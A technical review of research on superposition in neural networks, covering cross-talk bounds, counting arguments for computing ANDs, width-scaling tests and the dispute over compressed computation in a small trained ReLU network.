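Another approach is to ask how well a network arranges its directions. Cross-talk here means the reading of one feature when a different one is active, with each readout scaled so that its own feature gives 1. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* uses a lower bound on the average squared cross-talk between F features in d dimensions:

W(F, d) = (F − d) / (d(F − 1))

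The bound follows from the rank of the table of readings, which has a row for each readout and a column for each feature. The table has F ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most d, so its squared entries add up to at least F²/d. Subtracting the F ones on the diagonal and averaging over the remaining F(F − 1) entries gives W.

For 100 features in 50 dimensions, W is about 0.0101, so typical cross-talk is 0.1. With many more features than dimensions, W approaches 1/d, which is also the average squared overlap between random directions. A random code can therefore hardly be improved.

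The readouts need to be scaled so that each feature's own reading is 1. In one experiment without this constraint, an optimizer reducing the raw cross-talk shrank the readouts toward zero, and in 25 of 36 runs at least one feature could no longer be read.

A code's distance from the bound depends only on the leverages of its features. A feature has low leverage if the other directions can reproduce its direction with small coefficients. The leverages add up to d, so their average is d/F. With the best linear readout, the total squared cross-talk into a feature with leverage h is 1/h − 1. Two features with leverage 0.5 contribute a total of 2, while two with leverages 0.25 and 0.75 contribute about 3.33. Uneven leverages raise the total, so a code reaches the minimum exactly when all its leverages are equal.

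Random codes come close to the minimum squared cross-talk because they treat all features alike, and in a large space the leverages barely vary. In seven random codes with the same shapes as published matrices, the squared cross-talk was 1.0000 to 1.0005 times the minimum.

A code can reach the minimum average cross-talk exactly and still be useless. If d directions at right angles each represent two features, every leverage is 1/2, so the average cross-talk is at its minimum. But no method can tell which of the two features sharing a direction is active.

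These results weaken any claim that low cross-talk is evidence that a network learned an efficient geometry in training. Such a claim requires at least a comparison with a random code of the same shape.

*Superposition yields robust neural scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports a related measurement for language models. It treats each token as a feature and studies the directions in a model's final layer, which turns activations into token scores. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper's toy model has mean squared overlaps of 1/d and predicts that the loss falls as 1/d. A fit to several language models gave an exponent of 0.91. Shi and colleagues think this supports one interpretation of the final layer but leaves open why the loss falls. The final layer only reads features out, so the result concerns storage.

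### Forty published matrices

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* applies the bound to 40 matrices from published models. According to its main text, all 40 come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. But according to its abstract, only 24 come from sparse autoencoders, and the other 16 are weight matrices of a language model.

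The paper's own list supports the abstract, with 11 dictionaries for Qwen models, 3 for Pythia-160m and 10 for SmolLM2-135M, 24 in total. The remaining matrices are down-projections from LFM2.5-350M, a model that combines convolution and attention. Down-projections are the weights that carry the output of a layer's neurons back into the model's main activation vector, so the "features" in these matrices are 4,608 individual neurons writing into 1,024 dimensions. Their overlap follows from the model's design and doesn't show that the model computes more functions than it has neurons.

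All 40 matrices had more cross-talk than a random code of the same shape. The squared cross-talk was 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the minimum, so typical cross-talk was at most about 10 percent above the minimum. The layer mattered more than the size of the dictionary. For Pythia-160m, the ratio stayed at about 1.07 as the number of features per dimension rose from 5 to 85, whereas for the Qwen3-8B dictionaries it ranged from 1.02 to 1.20 across three layers.

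The paper also calculates how many features can be active before, in the worst case, at least one feature can't be recovered by any weighted sum and cutoff. The published matrices reached this point 4 to 40 active features earlier than the random codes. The paper describes the random codes as still safe there, but the calculation doesn't show that. It gives a number at which failure is certain, and a code can fail well before it. The calculation also uses the same leverages as the cross-talk ratio, so it is not independent evidence.

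Fitting an autoencoder might create the extra cross-talk by itself. The research group EleutherAI had published a suitable control for this, with autoencoders trained by the same recipe on SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialized copy of it. Across ten layers, the ratio ranged from 1.0105 to 1.1351 for the trained model and from 1.0038 to 1.0065 for the random copy.

Most of the excess therefore seems to come from what the model learned. A small part may come from the fitting, since a random code of this shape has a ratio of 1.0001. The comparison uses only one pair of models. Also, dictionary entries that never become active still affect the leverages, so two autoencoders that behave identically can get different scores.

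Training moved these codes away from the minimum. A researcher who looked for computation in superposition by searching for unusually low cross-talk would rank the random code first.

### Small networks trained on different losses

The paper also trained small networks to compute the ReLU of each input with half or a quarter as many neurons as inputs. Some networks minimized the squared error, and others minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the fourth-power loss leads to a network that probably does compute in superposition. The table compares the trained networks with untrained random codes, all with 200 neurons and 400 features. The recovery limit is the number of active features below which a weighted sum and a cutoff can recover every feature on every input.

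| Code | Squared cross-talk relative to the minimum | Recovery limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on fourth-power error | 1.0002 | 8.04 |
| Untrained | 1.0049 | 6.24 |
| Trained on squared error | 29.87 | 1.01 |

Across widths from 50 to 400, the ratio for networks trained on squared error ranged from 18.6 to 32.3. At width 50, their leverages ranged from 0.009 to 0.994, so some features nearly had a dimension to themselves while others were barely represented. One would expect this kind of imbalance from the naive solution. These networks still had the lower squared error on the task, 0.00083 against 0.00119 for the networks trained on fourth-power error.

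The cross-talk ratio clearly identifies the networks trained on squared error, but it hardly distinguishes the fourth-power networks from random codes. The recovery limit distinguishes them better. At this width, it was about two active features higher for the fourth-power networks than for random codes. The limit depends only on the input weights, so training the readouts of a random layer cannot close this gap. The advantage over random codes changes with width, which matters for claims about larger networks.

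Both columns still describe storage, because the paper calculates them from the input weights, before the ReLU acts. The tests of the networks' outputs have a similar problem, because they use inputs of 0 and 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. A network that copied its inputs to its outputs would therefore be correct. In training, however, inputs ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had to turn the negative ones into zero.

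On the test inputs, the ReLU set 48.6 percent of neuron inputs to zero in the fourth-power networks and 4.6 percent in the squared-error networks. The squared-error networks were therefore almost linear on these inputs. But the ReLU set 50 percent to zero in a random layer, so frequent zeroing is not evidence of useful computation.

### Noise that depends on computation

To learn about computation, a researcher has to measure the noise in the computed functions. If k features are active, k(k − 1)/2 pairwise ANDs equal 1. If a layer represents all the ANDs along random directions, the noise law applies to the number of active ANDs, so the noise should grow almost in proportion to k. With 2,500 dimensions, going from 5 to 25 active features raises the noise in a feature reading from 0.04 to 0.10, and raises the noise in an AND reading from 0.06 to 0.35. The bound of Hänni and colleagues for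 a layer that computes ANDs also grows in proportion to k, up to logarithmic factors.

In a network that approximates each AND by a weighted sum of two stored features, the noise should grow only as √k, so the test would help distinguish ANDs from linear mixtures. It would not rule out a random layer, where the neurons' outputs grow as √k and the part that carries the AND shrinks as 1/√k, so the relative noise also grows in proportion to k. A network that computes only a short list of ANDs would have fewer active outputs, and its noise might grow more slowly.

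Checking all outputs at once helps detect the naive solution. Suppose a layer with 2,475 neurons computes exactly half of the 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 features. When three features are active, three ANDs should equal 1, and the layer misses 1.5 of them on average. More than 99.9 percent of its outputs are correct, but it gets every output right on only about one in eight such inputs.

This check requires linear readouts with no cutoff afterward, and their errors must stay below 1/4, the error that a weighted sum of the inputs can achieve. If a layer has fewer neurons than functions and meets this bound for all 4,950 ANDs at once, on nearly every sparse input, then the functions must share neurons. However, a wide enough random layer would also pass.

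| Measurement | Can storage alone produce it? | Can an untrained layer produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in feature readings grows as √k | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-talk close to the minimum | Yes | Yes |
| Higher recovery limit than a random code | Yes | Not on average |
| Errors that occur in bunches | Yes, if gates are attached to the stored features | Yes |
| Noise in AND readouts grows in proportion to k | Not if the readouts are sums of stored features | Yes |
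| Linear readouts of all ANDs within less than 1/4 at once | No, if the layer's input holds the features only linearly | Yes, if it is wide enough |

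## How the number of functions should grow with width

Noise measurements show how well a layer computes functions that a researcher has already chosen. The theory also predicts how many functions a layer can compute and how fast that number grows with width. A layer with a separate neuron for each function gains one function per added neuron. If functions share neurons, the layer can gain many more per added neuron, up to the limit set by how much information its weights can hold.

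### A lower bound from counting

Adler and Shavit prove such a limit for a broad class of tasks, including lists of pairwise ANDs. A network that can perform any task in the class when given suitable parameters needs on the order of m′ log m′ bits to specify them, where m′ is the number of outputs. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. If the parameters also fill a fixed number of square matrices, with one row and one column per neuron, it needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n functions.

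The proof treats the parameters as a message. Given m′ pairs of inputs, a network could output their ANDs in any of m′! orders, where m′! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m′. Three ANDs, for example, have six possible orders.

1. Alice and Bob agree on one architecture and number all the orders.
2. Alice picks a number and looks up the parameters that make the network list the ANDs in the matching order.
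3. She sends Bob only these parameters.
4. Bob runs the network on m′ test inputs, each of which activates a single pair. The output that turns on shows him the position of that pair's AND.
5. After all the test inputs, Bob knows the order and therefore Alice's number.

The parameters can encode any of the m′! orders of m′ ANDs, so for nearly all orders they need at least about log₂(m′!) bits. For a million ANDs, that is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, a network would need 2.3 million parameters, which fill a square matrix with about 1,520 rows.

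The argument still works if the network is wrong on, say, 10 percent of the test inputs. Alice then uses only orders that differ from one another on more than 20 percent of those inputs, and Bob picks the order closest to what he observes. For a million ANDs, enough orders remain that specifying one takes about 14.5 million bits. The error rate is measured on these test inputs because each makes one AND equal 1. On arbitrary inputs with two active features, a short list of ANDs would nearly always be all zeros, and a network could score well by always outputting zeros.

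### A construction that comes close

Adler and Shavit also build a network with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters. The neuron count exceeds the lower bound by a factor of only √(log m′), which is about 4 for a million ANDs, ignoring constants. The network gives exact answers when at most two inputs are active.

In the simplest case, each input belongs to only one AND. The construction assigns a random set of neurons to each AND and connects both of its inputs to every neuron in the set. A bias of −1 again keeps the neurons inactive unless both inputs are active, apart from noise where sets overlap. The next layer averages over each set and writes the result to a new random set, and cutoffs remove the remaining noise. These steps are defined using large matrices with a row or column for every feature, but Adler and Shavit multiply the matrices together in advance,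 so the finished network stores only n × n weights per layer.

Inputs that belong to more than m′^(1/4) ANDs (about 31 for a million ANDs) would spread their signal over too many sets, so they use a shared code instead.

### Why a single task can need far fewer neurons

The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every task in a family, so a particular task may need fewer bits. Most orders of a million ANDs have no short description, but some do, such as the order that sorts the input pairs by index. A network built for one such order could have far fewer parameters.

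The universal AND network is an example. For the ANDs of all pairs of m features, the bound is slightly more than m neurons, yet the construction of Hänni and colleagues needs only a power of log m. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results concern different tasks. A universal AND network always computes the same set of functions, so its parameters don't have to specify which ones.

If the order of the outputs is ignored, a network that must be able to compute any chosen set of m′ pairs out of P possible pairs needs at least m′ log₂(P/m′) bits in its parameters. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the bound for choosing 10,000 of them is about 56,000 bits. The bound for choosing all of them is zero, because there is only one way to do it.

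The order of the outputs still requires information, but in the universal AND network the readout weights supply it, and the neuron count doesn't include them. Each AND has its own readout, so the network that Newgas trained, with 1,000 neurons and 4,950 ANDs, has about 5 million readout weights. These can easily hold the roughly 54,000 bits needed to specify the order. Newgas made the readout matrix large on purpose, so that the number of neurons would limit the network rather than the number of parameters.

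It is less clear how the bound applies to a language model, since a trained model computes one particular function. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the proof by considering one architecture trained on differently shuffled copies of a text. If this always produced clearly different functions, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits for a text of r words. They don't prove this, and even if it holds, it would limit what the architecture can learn, not how many functions a given trained model computes.

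### Doubling the width

One test based on the bounds is to train networks of increasing width on a pool of unrelated functions and count how many each network computes within a fixed error. The pool must contain more functions than the widest network can compute, or the count will level off because the functions run out. The table shows how much the count could grow if every layer doubles in width.

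| Explanation | Largest growth in the count |
|---|---|
| A few functions mixed into many outputs | None |
| One neuron per function | 2 times |
| Alternating AND and correction layers of Hänni and colleagues | About 2.8 times |
| Shared neurons at the limit of Adler and Shavit | About 3.6 times, from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons |
| One fixed task with a free readout for every output | No fixed limit |

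If the number of functions grew by much more than a factor of two when width doubled, that would count against the view that each function has its own neurons. Growth of exactly two would be harder to interpret, because a network could compute ten functions per neuron at every width. The ratio of functions to neurons therefore matters as well as the growth in the number of functions.

Nobody can list all the functions in a language model, so the ratio is unknown, but a sample could still show how the number of functions grows with width. If a model computes 5 percent of a large random sample of rare functions, a model twice as wide should compute about 10 percent if each function has its own neurons, and up to 18 percent if functions share neurons.

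The comparison works only if several other things stay the same:

- Sparsity. Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout error grows as the square of the number of active inputs and falls in proportion to width. Doubling the number of active inputs would therefore take four times as many neurons for the same error.
- Precision. Storing each weight with twice as many bits doubles the information in the network without changing its width.
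- Depth. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the parameter count of a standard transformer, the usual architecture of language models, grows roughly as depth times width squared. At a fixed total size, doubling the width cuts the depth to a quarter.
- Training. Wider networks may need more steps to approach their capacity, so an equal number of steps can make their advantage look smaller than it is.

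The error standard must also stay fixed, because the result can depend entirely on it. Newgas varied the width on the universal AND task and found the same dense circuit at almost every width, with more noise in narrower layers. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per AND, the network spread each AND across all the neurons. All the ANDs in such a network have similar errors, so almost none would meet a strict standard and almost all would meet a loose one. Doubling the width reduces the typical error by about 30 percent, which could add no functions or thousands, depending on the error limit the researcher set.

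### Width sweeps in trained networks

Multitask sparse parity, a task introduced in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), comes closest to providing a count of learned functions. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones in a particular subset of the input bits is odd or even. Extra input bits indicate which subtask to solve, so each input involves only one subtask. According to *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), the loss on each subtask drops sharply at a particular network size, amount of data or training step, so researchers can count the subtasks a network has learned.

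The original paper counts learned subtasks as the training set grows. The count agreed with the theory only when the researchers included subtasks learned after early stopping would have ended training. The paper reports how the loss scales with network size.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also measured loss against network size on this task, and its results give a rough estimate of how the number of learned subtasks grows with size. Suppose the i-th most common subtask has frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and a network learns the n most common subtasks and guesses on the rest. The loss then falls as n^(1−α). With the best optimizer settings, the measured exponents for the fall in loss with the number of parameters tended to lie between (α − 1)/α and α − 1. If α is 1.5, doubling the number of parameters would then increase the number of learned subtasks by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.

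This is no faster than the growth expected with separate neurons, but the experiment isn't a good test of sharing. If the network has one hidden layer, as in the original experiments, and its inputs and outputs stay fixed, doubling the hidden width only doubles the number of weights and therefore the information limit. A network already near that limit could not show faster growth. A fair test would also widen the neighboring layers. The exponents also changed with the optimizer settings, which suggests that training was part of the limit.

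*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) counts neurons that respond similarly across separately trained networks, rather than functions. The number of these matching neurons grows more slowly than the total number of neurons, a trend absent in untrained networks. The paper attributes this to important features getting neurons that respond to little else, which are easy to match, while the other neurons mix features differently in each network. This is consistent with features sharing neurons more in larger networks, but mixed neurons can store features without computing more functions.

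None of these studies counts how many functions a trained network serves at a fixed error as all its layers widen.

### A prediction recorded in advance

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* used results at 50, 100 and 200 neurons to predict the recovery limit at 400 neurons for networks trained on fourth-power error. The researchers recorded the prediction, 10.79, in the run's configuration file before running the experiment. The measured limit was 10.510, which is 2.6 percent lower.

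| Neurons | Limit after training | Limit of an untrained code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 3.16 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 4.43 | 1.36 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 6.24 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 8.91 | 1.18 |

The predicted limit grows smoothly over this range, but three points are not many for fitting a growth law. The limit grows roughly as width to the power 0.41 for trained networks and 0.50 for untrained codes, so the relative advantage of training shrinks as width increases. The absolute advantage peaked at 1.80 active features at 200 neurons and fell to 1.60 at 400. If both trends continued, the advantage would disappear at about 3,000 neurons, though that is far outside the measured range. All the networks trained for 50,000 steps, so the widest ones may have needed more training.

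This sweep kept the number of features at twice the number of neurons, so it measures how many features can be active at once. A second set of runs used four features per neuron. With 200 neurons and 800 features, the recovery limit was 5.62, close to the 6.02 for 100 neurons and 200 features. Doubling the width allowed four times as many features at nearly the same limit. This resembles the growth predicted for shared neurons, but the recovery limit describes only storage, which can grow even faster.

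### The width exponent in language models

The main width measurement for language models is the loss exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 that Liu and colleagues fitted. They used four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and modeled the loss as a constant plus a term that falls as a power of width. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from an earlier scaling law for the Chinchilla models.

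The toy model predicts an exponent of 1 if the network represents all the features and the feature frequencies are not too uneven. If the network represents only the most common features, the exponent depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. The match with language models supports the view that these models store many features in superposition.

The fit provides much less evidence about computation. The toy model leaves out the transformer layers, where most of a language model's computation takes place. The number of features, one per token, also stays fixed as the width grows. The real models got deeper as they got wider, and Liu and colleagues expect limited depth to contribute a similar amount of loss, so the fit does not isolate the effect of width.

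Other mechanisms would also produce an exponent near 1. Averaging many noisy copies of the same computation makes the squared error fall as 1/width, although Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. The squared error of the shared ANDs in Newgas's network falls at the same rate. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites two later studies of language models that support inverse-width scaling. More measurements of this kind would make the exponent more certain but wouldn't show which mechanism produces it.

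### What a count cannot identify

Even if a reliable count of functions nearly quadrupled when the width doubled, memorization could explain the growth. Adler and Shavit compare their task with memorizing arbitrary pairs of inputs and outputs. Under some assumptions, a network can memorize Q pairs with about √Q neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling the width would also nearly quadruple the number of pairs. Fast growth would therefore rule out a lookup table with one neuron per entry, but not memorization that spreads information over the weights.

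Counting dimensions instead of neurons is even less informative. In the formulas of Li and colleagues, the required width grows with the logarithm of the number of features. If the number of active features stays small and fixed, a vector twice as wide can therefore support the pairwise ANDs of a million features instead of a thousand. But each AND still has its own threshold unit, so no neurons are shared.

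A more extreme example needs no neurons. Suppose exactly two of 100 features are active. Number the features from 1 to 100, and record the sum of the active features' numbers and the sum of their squares. If the sums are 12 and 80, the product of the two numbers is (12² − 80)/2 = 32, so the active features are 4 and 8. Two coordinates are therefore enough to determine all 4,950 pairwise ANDs.

More generally, 2k coordinates are enough to identify any k active features and their strengths, however many features there are. One way is to give each feature a different number and let coordinate j, for j from 0 to 2k − 1, be the sum of the active features' numbers raised to the power j, each weighted by the feature's strength. Two different inputs can't have the same coordinates, because their difference would then involve at most 2k features and have sums of zero, but the lists of powers for any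 2k features are linearly independent.

With ten active features among a million, 20 coordinates therefore carry all 500 billion ANDs. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the inputs, so any linear readout of the coordinates is too, and no such readout can approximate an AND with error below 1/4 on every input. The decoder has to do all the nonlinear computation by solving a system of equations. The coordinates would also need extreme precision, since a million to the nineteenth power has 115 digits. For the same case, Li and colleagues' formula for simple threshold gates on a random code gives about 1,400 dimensions. A count of functions is therefore meaningful only if the decoder is specified, and only a linear readout leaves the nonlinear computation to the layer itself.

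## The dispute over compressed computation in small trained networks

The dispute concerns a toy task with linear readouts and a known number of functions. In every version, 50 ReLU neurons must produce the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Work on this task led first to a claim of computation in superposition, then to a refutation, and then to a new claim about a modified network.

### The original model

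Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, designed the task to test a method of parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that each carry out one function. Each input is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. On average, one of the 100 inputs is active at a time. The network has four steps:

1. A fixed random matrix converts the inputs into a vector of 1,000 numbers, in which each input has its own random direction of length 1.
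2. The 50 neurons read this vector, and trained weights turn their outputs into a second vector of the same size.
3. The network adds the two vectors. The path that carries the first vector past the neurons is a residual connection.
4. The readout for each input measures the sum along that input's direction.

The correct output for an input x is x + ReLU(x). The residual connection supplies the x, so the neurons only need to add ReLU(x).

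The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 per input, below the naive solution's 0.083. It also handled all 100 inputs nearly alike, rather than handling only half of them well. When one input was 1 and the rest were 0, its readout was about 1.6 instead of 2, so the neurons added about 0.6 when they should have added 1.

Both observations suggested that the 100 functions shared the 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues nevertheless introduced a separate term, "compressed computation", because they suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. Their experiments did not settle the question. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) then used the same model to test a second decomposition method, which gave researchers a practical reason to find out how the network worked.

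### A hidden linear part in the target

Bhagat and colleagues noticed that the residual connection does not deliver x exactly. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so each readout also picks up a little of every other active input. If M is the 100 × 100 matrix that describes the difference between x and what the connection delivers, then:

- The residual connection delivers x − Mx.
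- The correct output is x + ReLU(x).
- The neurons must therefore supply ReLU(x) + Mx.

M has zeros on its diagonal and entries of about 0.03 or −0.03 elsewhere. If input 7 is 1 and the others are 0, the neurons should add 1 to output 7 and about 0.03 or −0.03 to each of the other 99 outputs. These small additions are a linear mixture of the inputs, and nobody had intended the network to learn this part of the target.

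This let Bhagat and colleagues remove the 1,000-dimensional vector and the residual connection. They trained a plain layer of 50 neurons on the target ReLU(x) + Mx and reproduced the original results. They could now change M without changing anything else.

First, they replaced M with random numbers. The network still beat the naive loss on sparse inputs, and when the random M was symmetric, like the original, the results matched the original ones almost exactly. They then varied the typical size of the entries from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell steadily to a minimum near 0.03, then rose. With M set to zero, the network did not beat the naive loss on sparse inputs.

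Bhagat and colleagues also tested whether mixing had only helped training find a good way to share neurons, one that would then work without mixing. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on the target without mixing. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level.

The weights were also evidence of M's role. The neurons' input and output directions lay mostly within the 50-dimensional subspace spanned by the directions that M stretches most. When the researchers left out the ReLU and multiplied the two weight matrices, the product preserved about 50 of these directions and strongly weakened the rest. Its entries also correlated strongly with those of M.

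Finally, they built a network from M alone, without training. They factorized M into two matrices, one with no negative entries, and used the factors as weights. This network also beat the naive loss over a range of mixing sizes, but it did not match the trained network's loss, and its weights were less sparse.

### How mixing can lower the loss

Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the mechanism. A rough calculation shows how a network can benefit from the mixing. Suppose only one input is active and no neuron has a negative input weight. The trained network has almost no negative input weights, so the second assumption is nearly true. Negative inputs then produce no output. The responses to positive inputs form a 100 × 100 table, which should equal the identity matrix plus M. But the network has only 50 neurons, so the table's rank is at most 50.

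Without M, the total squared error is at least 50, by the same rank argument as for the table of ANDs. M makes the target larger in some directions and smaller in others, so the network can fit the 50 largest directions and leave out the 50 smallest, which add less error. For a random symmetric M with entries of about 0.032, this reduces the error from 50 to about 28. Failing to reproduce the mixing part for negative inputs adds about 10.

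Dividing these totals by 600 gives a loss per input, since there are 100 inputs, each is positive half the time, and the average square of an active input is 1/3. The result is about 0.064, close to the trained network's 0.06. The naive solution's total of 50 becomes 0.083.

The same calculation predicts that an active input of 1 produces 0.63 at its own output, which agrees with the observed 0.6. All inputs should get similar responses, because the 50 directions don't favor particular inputs. The predicted loss is lowest for entries of about 0.028, close to the measured 0.03. The calculation does not explain why both weight matrices were sparse.

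Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the naive solution at that size, while smaller vectors caused too much interference. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by 0.032 on average, which is close to the most helpful amount of mixing. In effect, they had selected a setting in which the unintended part of the target helped close to the most it could.

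### What the refutation shows

The results refute the original argument for computation in superposition, because the lower loss came from the mixing. They are weaker evidence that networks trained on this task never share neurons. With one active input and no biases, the rank argument shows that no layer of 50 neurons can get a loss below 0.083 on the target without mixing, even with negative weights. The test required a loss below the naive loss, so even a network that shared its neurons could not have passed it.

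This limit loosens a little when several inputs are active, but a network that shared its neurons would still have been unlikely to pass the test. The average squared error was the wrong measure for detecting sharing, whether it seemed to support the claim or refute it. The spread of errors across the 100 functions is more informative if the target contains no mixing.

Shi and colleagues point out that the loss curves in the refutation come from single runs, without error bars. This criticism is reasonable but probably not serious, because the drop from 0.083 to 0.06 is large, several choices of M gave similar curves, and the rank argument leads to the same conclusion without any training.

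Bhagat and colleagues also resolved the original puzzle about sparsity. They tested each network at many levels of sparsity and found two kinds of solution. Networks trained with up to about 5 percent of inputs active relied on the mixing, and did worse when many inputs were active. Networks trained with 20 percent or more active gave about half the inputs a neuron each and added a constant offset to the remaining outputs. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at its training sparsity, so their results switched from the first solution to the second as inputs became denser. This hid how much the first solution depended on sparsity.

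### Changing the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim revived the claim in July 2026 with a modified network. They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and let two inputs be active on average. They also trained the network on the average fourth power of the error instead of the average square. They wanted a network that ignored half the functions to have a high loss.

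The effect of the loss follows from a simple trade-off. For 100 features in 50 dimensions, the smallest possible cross-talk is typically about 0.1. Suppose a network responds to an active input of 1 with an output of s, and leaks about 0.1s into each of the other 99 outputs. The total errors are then:

- Squared: (1 − s)² + 99 × (0.1s)², or about (1 − s)² + s²
- Fourth power: (1 − s)⁴ + 99 × (0.1s)⁴, or about (1 − s)⁴ + 0.01s⁴

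The squared error is lowest at s = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. The naive solution also averages 0.5, because it has an error of 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half. Under the fourth power, the naive solution still averages 0.5, but sharing achieves about 0.006 at s = 0.82, because many small errors now add up to far less than one large error.

In the trained network, the response to positive inputs had a measured slope of about 0.81, almost exactly what this trade-off predicts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explain the weakened outputs by noting that a smaller response leaks less into the inactive outputs. At that slope the squared error is about 0.7, worse than the naive solution, so training on squared error does not favor this arrangement.

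The experiments matched this reasoning. Under squared error, the network learned the naive solution even without the residual connection. The relative spread of the errors (standard deviation divided by mean) was 0.999, as expected of the naive solution. Under the fourth-power loss it was about 0.03, and other exponents between 2.5 and 8 gave values from 0.028 to 0.046. Ten training runs with different random starting points differed by at most 0.003.

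The network also had a far lower fourth-power loss than three alternatives. The naive solution's loss was about 28 times as high, and adding a constant offset to the ignored outputs only reduced this to 26 times. A random network's loss was 56 times as high.

### Codewords of five to seven neurons

The trained network's input weights fall into two clearly separate groups, with most around −0.02 and the rest around 0.34. The neurons with weights near 0.34 for a given input form that input's codeword. Each codeword contains 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. On average, two codewords share only about 0.5 neurons.

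When one input is 1, each neuron in its codeword receives about 0.34. The other neurons receive about −0.02, which the ReLU turns into zero. The readout for that input combines the outputs of its codeword neurons to give about 0.81. When the input is −1, the codeword neurons output zero and the others receive only about 0.02 each, so the readout is close to 0. A linear function without a constant that gave 0.81 for an input of 1 would give −0.81 for an input of −1, so the network computes something nonlinear.

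The trained readouts closely match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (the matrix that best reverses them), with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Replacing the readouts with this pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15 percent.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then swapped codewords to test whether they identify the inputs. They took the activations that one input produced on its codeword neurons and placed them on another input's codeword neurons. If the choice of neurons identifies the input, the second input's output should then be the largest. This happened for every pair they tested, though they only tested pairs with codewords of equal length. The exact activation values evidently don't matter much for identifying the input.

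The swap intervenes on the network, but it is not a very demanding test because its outcome could be guessed from the weights. The readouts are almost the inverse of the input weights, and the codewords overlap little. The test confirms how the readout works but does not show how well the network handles several active inputs at once.

A stricter test is whether a simple description can replace the trained weights. The researchers kept the list of codewords and replaced the 10,000 trained weights with three numbers: one value for weights inside a codeword, one for weights outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse readout. This gave a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. They also tried codewords they designed themselves, each with five neurons.

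| Codewords used with the three numbers | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Random, with each neuron in equally many codewords | 1.67 |
| Random, after reducing overlaps | 1.36 |
| Each neuron in equally many codewords, after reducing overlaps | 1.12 |
| Taken from the trained network | 1.13 |

Under this description, designed codewords work as well as the learned ones if their overlaps are small and they spread the load evenly across the neurons. Researchers who find such codes should therefore not expect the particular assignment of inputs to neurons to mean anything.

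Three numbers don't fully describe the network's weights. The large weights vary by about 17 percent, and forcing them to be equal makes the network perform worse. Neurons in more codewords (those with a higher load) tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67 percent of the variation. But uneven load can't be the whole reason, because the weights varied nearly as much when they were fitted individually to a designed code in which every neuron had the same load.

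### Which controls made the difference

The original network would have passed some of the tests that the new one passes, since it beat the naive loss and treated all its inputs alike. But its advantage came from a linear mixture in its target. The new network's target has no such mixture, so the network can't gain anything by fitting a linear part that the experimenter overlooked.

| Check | Original network | Fourth-power network |
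|---|---|---|
| Lower loss than the naive solution | Yes | Yes |
| Similar treatment of all inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage on a target without mixing | No | Yes |
| Lower loss than a random network | Not reported | Yes |
| Outputs follow swapped codewords | Not reported | Yes |

Evenly spread errors on a target without mixing are not quite enough to show computation in superposition. For example, each neuron in a network could add two inputs and send half of its output to each of their two readouts. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, both outputs are 0.5. All 100 functions have the same error, and the total fourth-power error is 1/8, a quarter of the naive solution's 1/2. But the two outputs in each pair are always identical, so the network computes only 50 different functions.

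The trained network's loss was 28 times lower than the naive solution's, not four times, so it must distinguish its inputs much better than the paired network does. The swap test also shows that different codewords lead to different outputs. The mean loss is therefore evidence here when compared with the right alternatives. Comparing it with the naive solution alone would not have ruled out the paired network.

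*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* offers a comparison for the random-layer explanation. It trained only the readouts of random layers on the fourth-power loss, and these readouts achieved about 4.5 times lower loss than a pseudoinverse of the same random weights. If the random network with 56 times the loss of the fully trained network used a pseudoinverse readout, the same improvement would still leave it with roughly 12 times the loss. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different settings, but it suggests that the learned input weights matter.

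The same paper independently checks the main result. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of the original study, the refutation and the revival, but this paper shares no authors with them. Its team also trained networks on both losses and measured the same contrast in cross-talk between the losses at every width. However, the team measured how well the layers store their inputs and did not repeat the codeword swap.

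### How far the result extends

The fourth-power network is good evidence that ordinary gradient training can produce computation in superposition in a small layer. It meets the definition, although its approximation is fairly coarse, since an active output is typically about 19 percent too small even without interference from other inputs.

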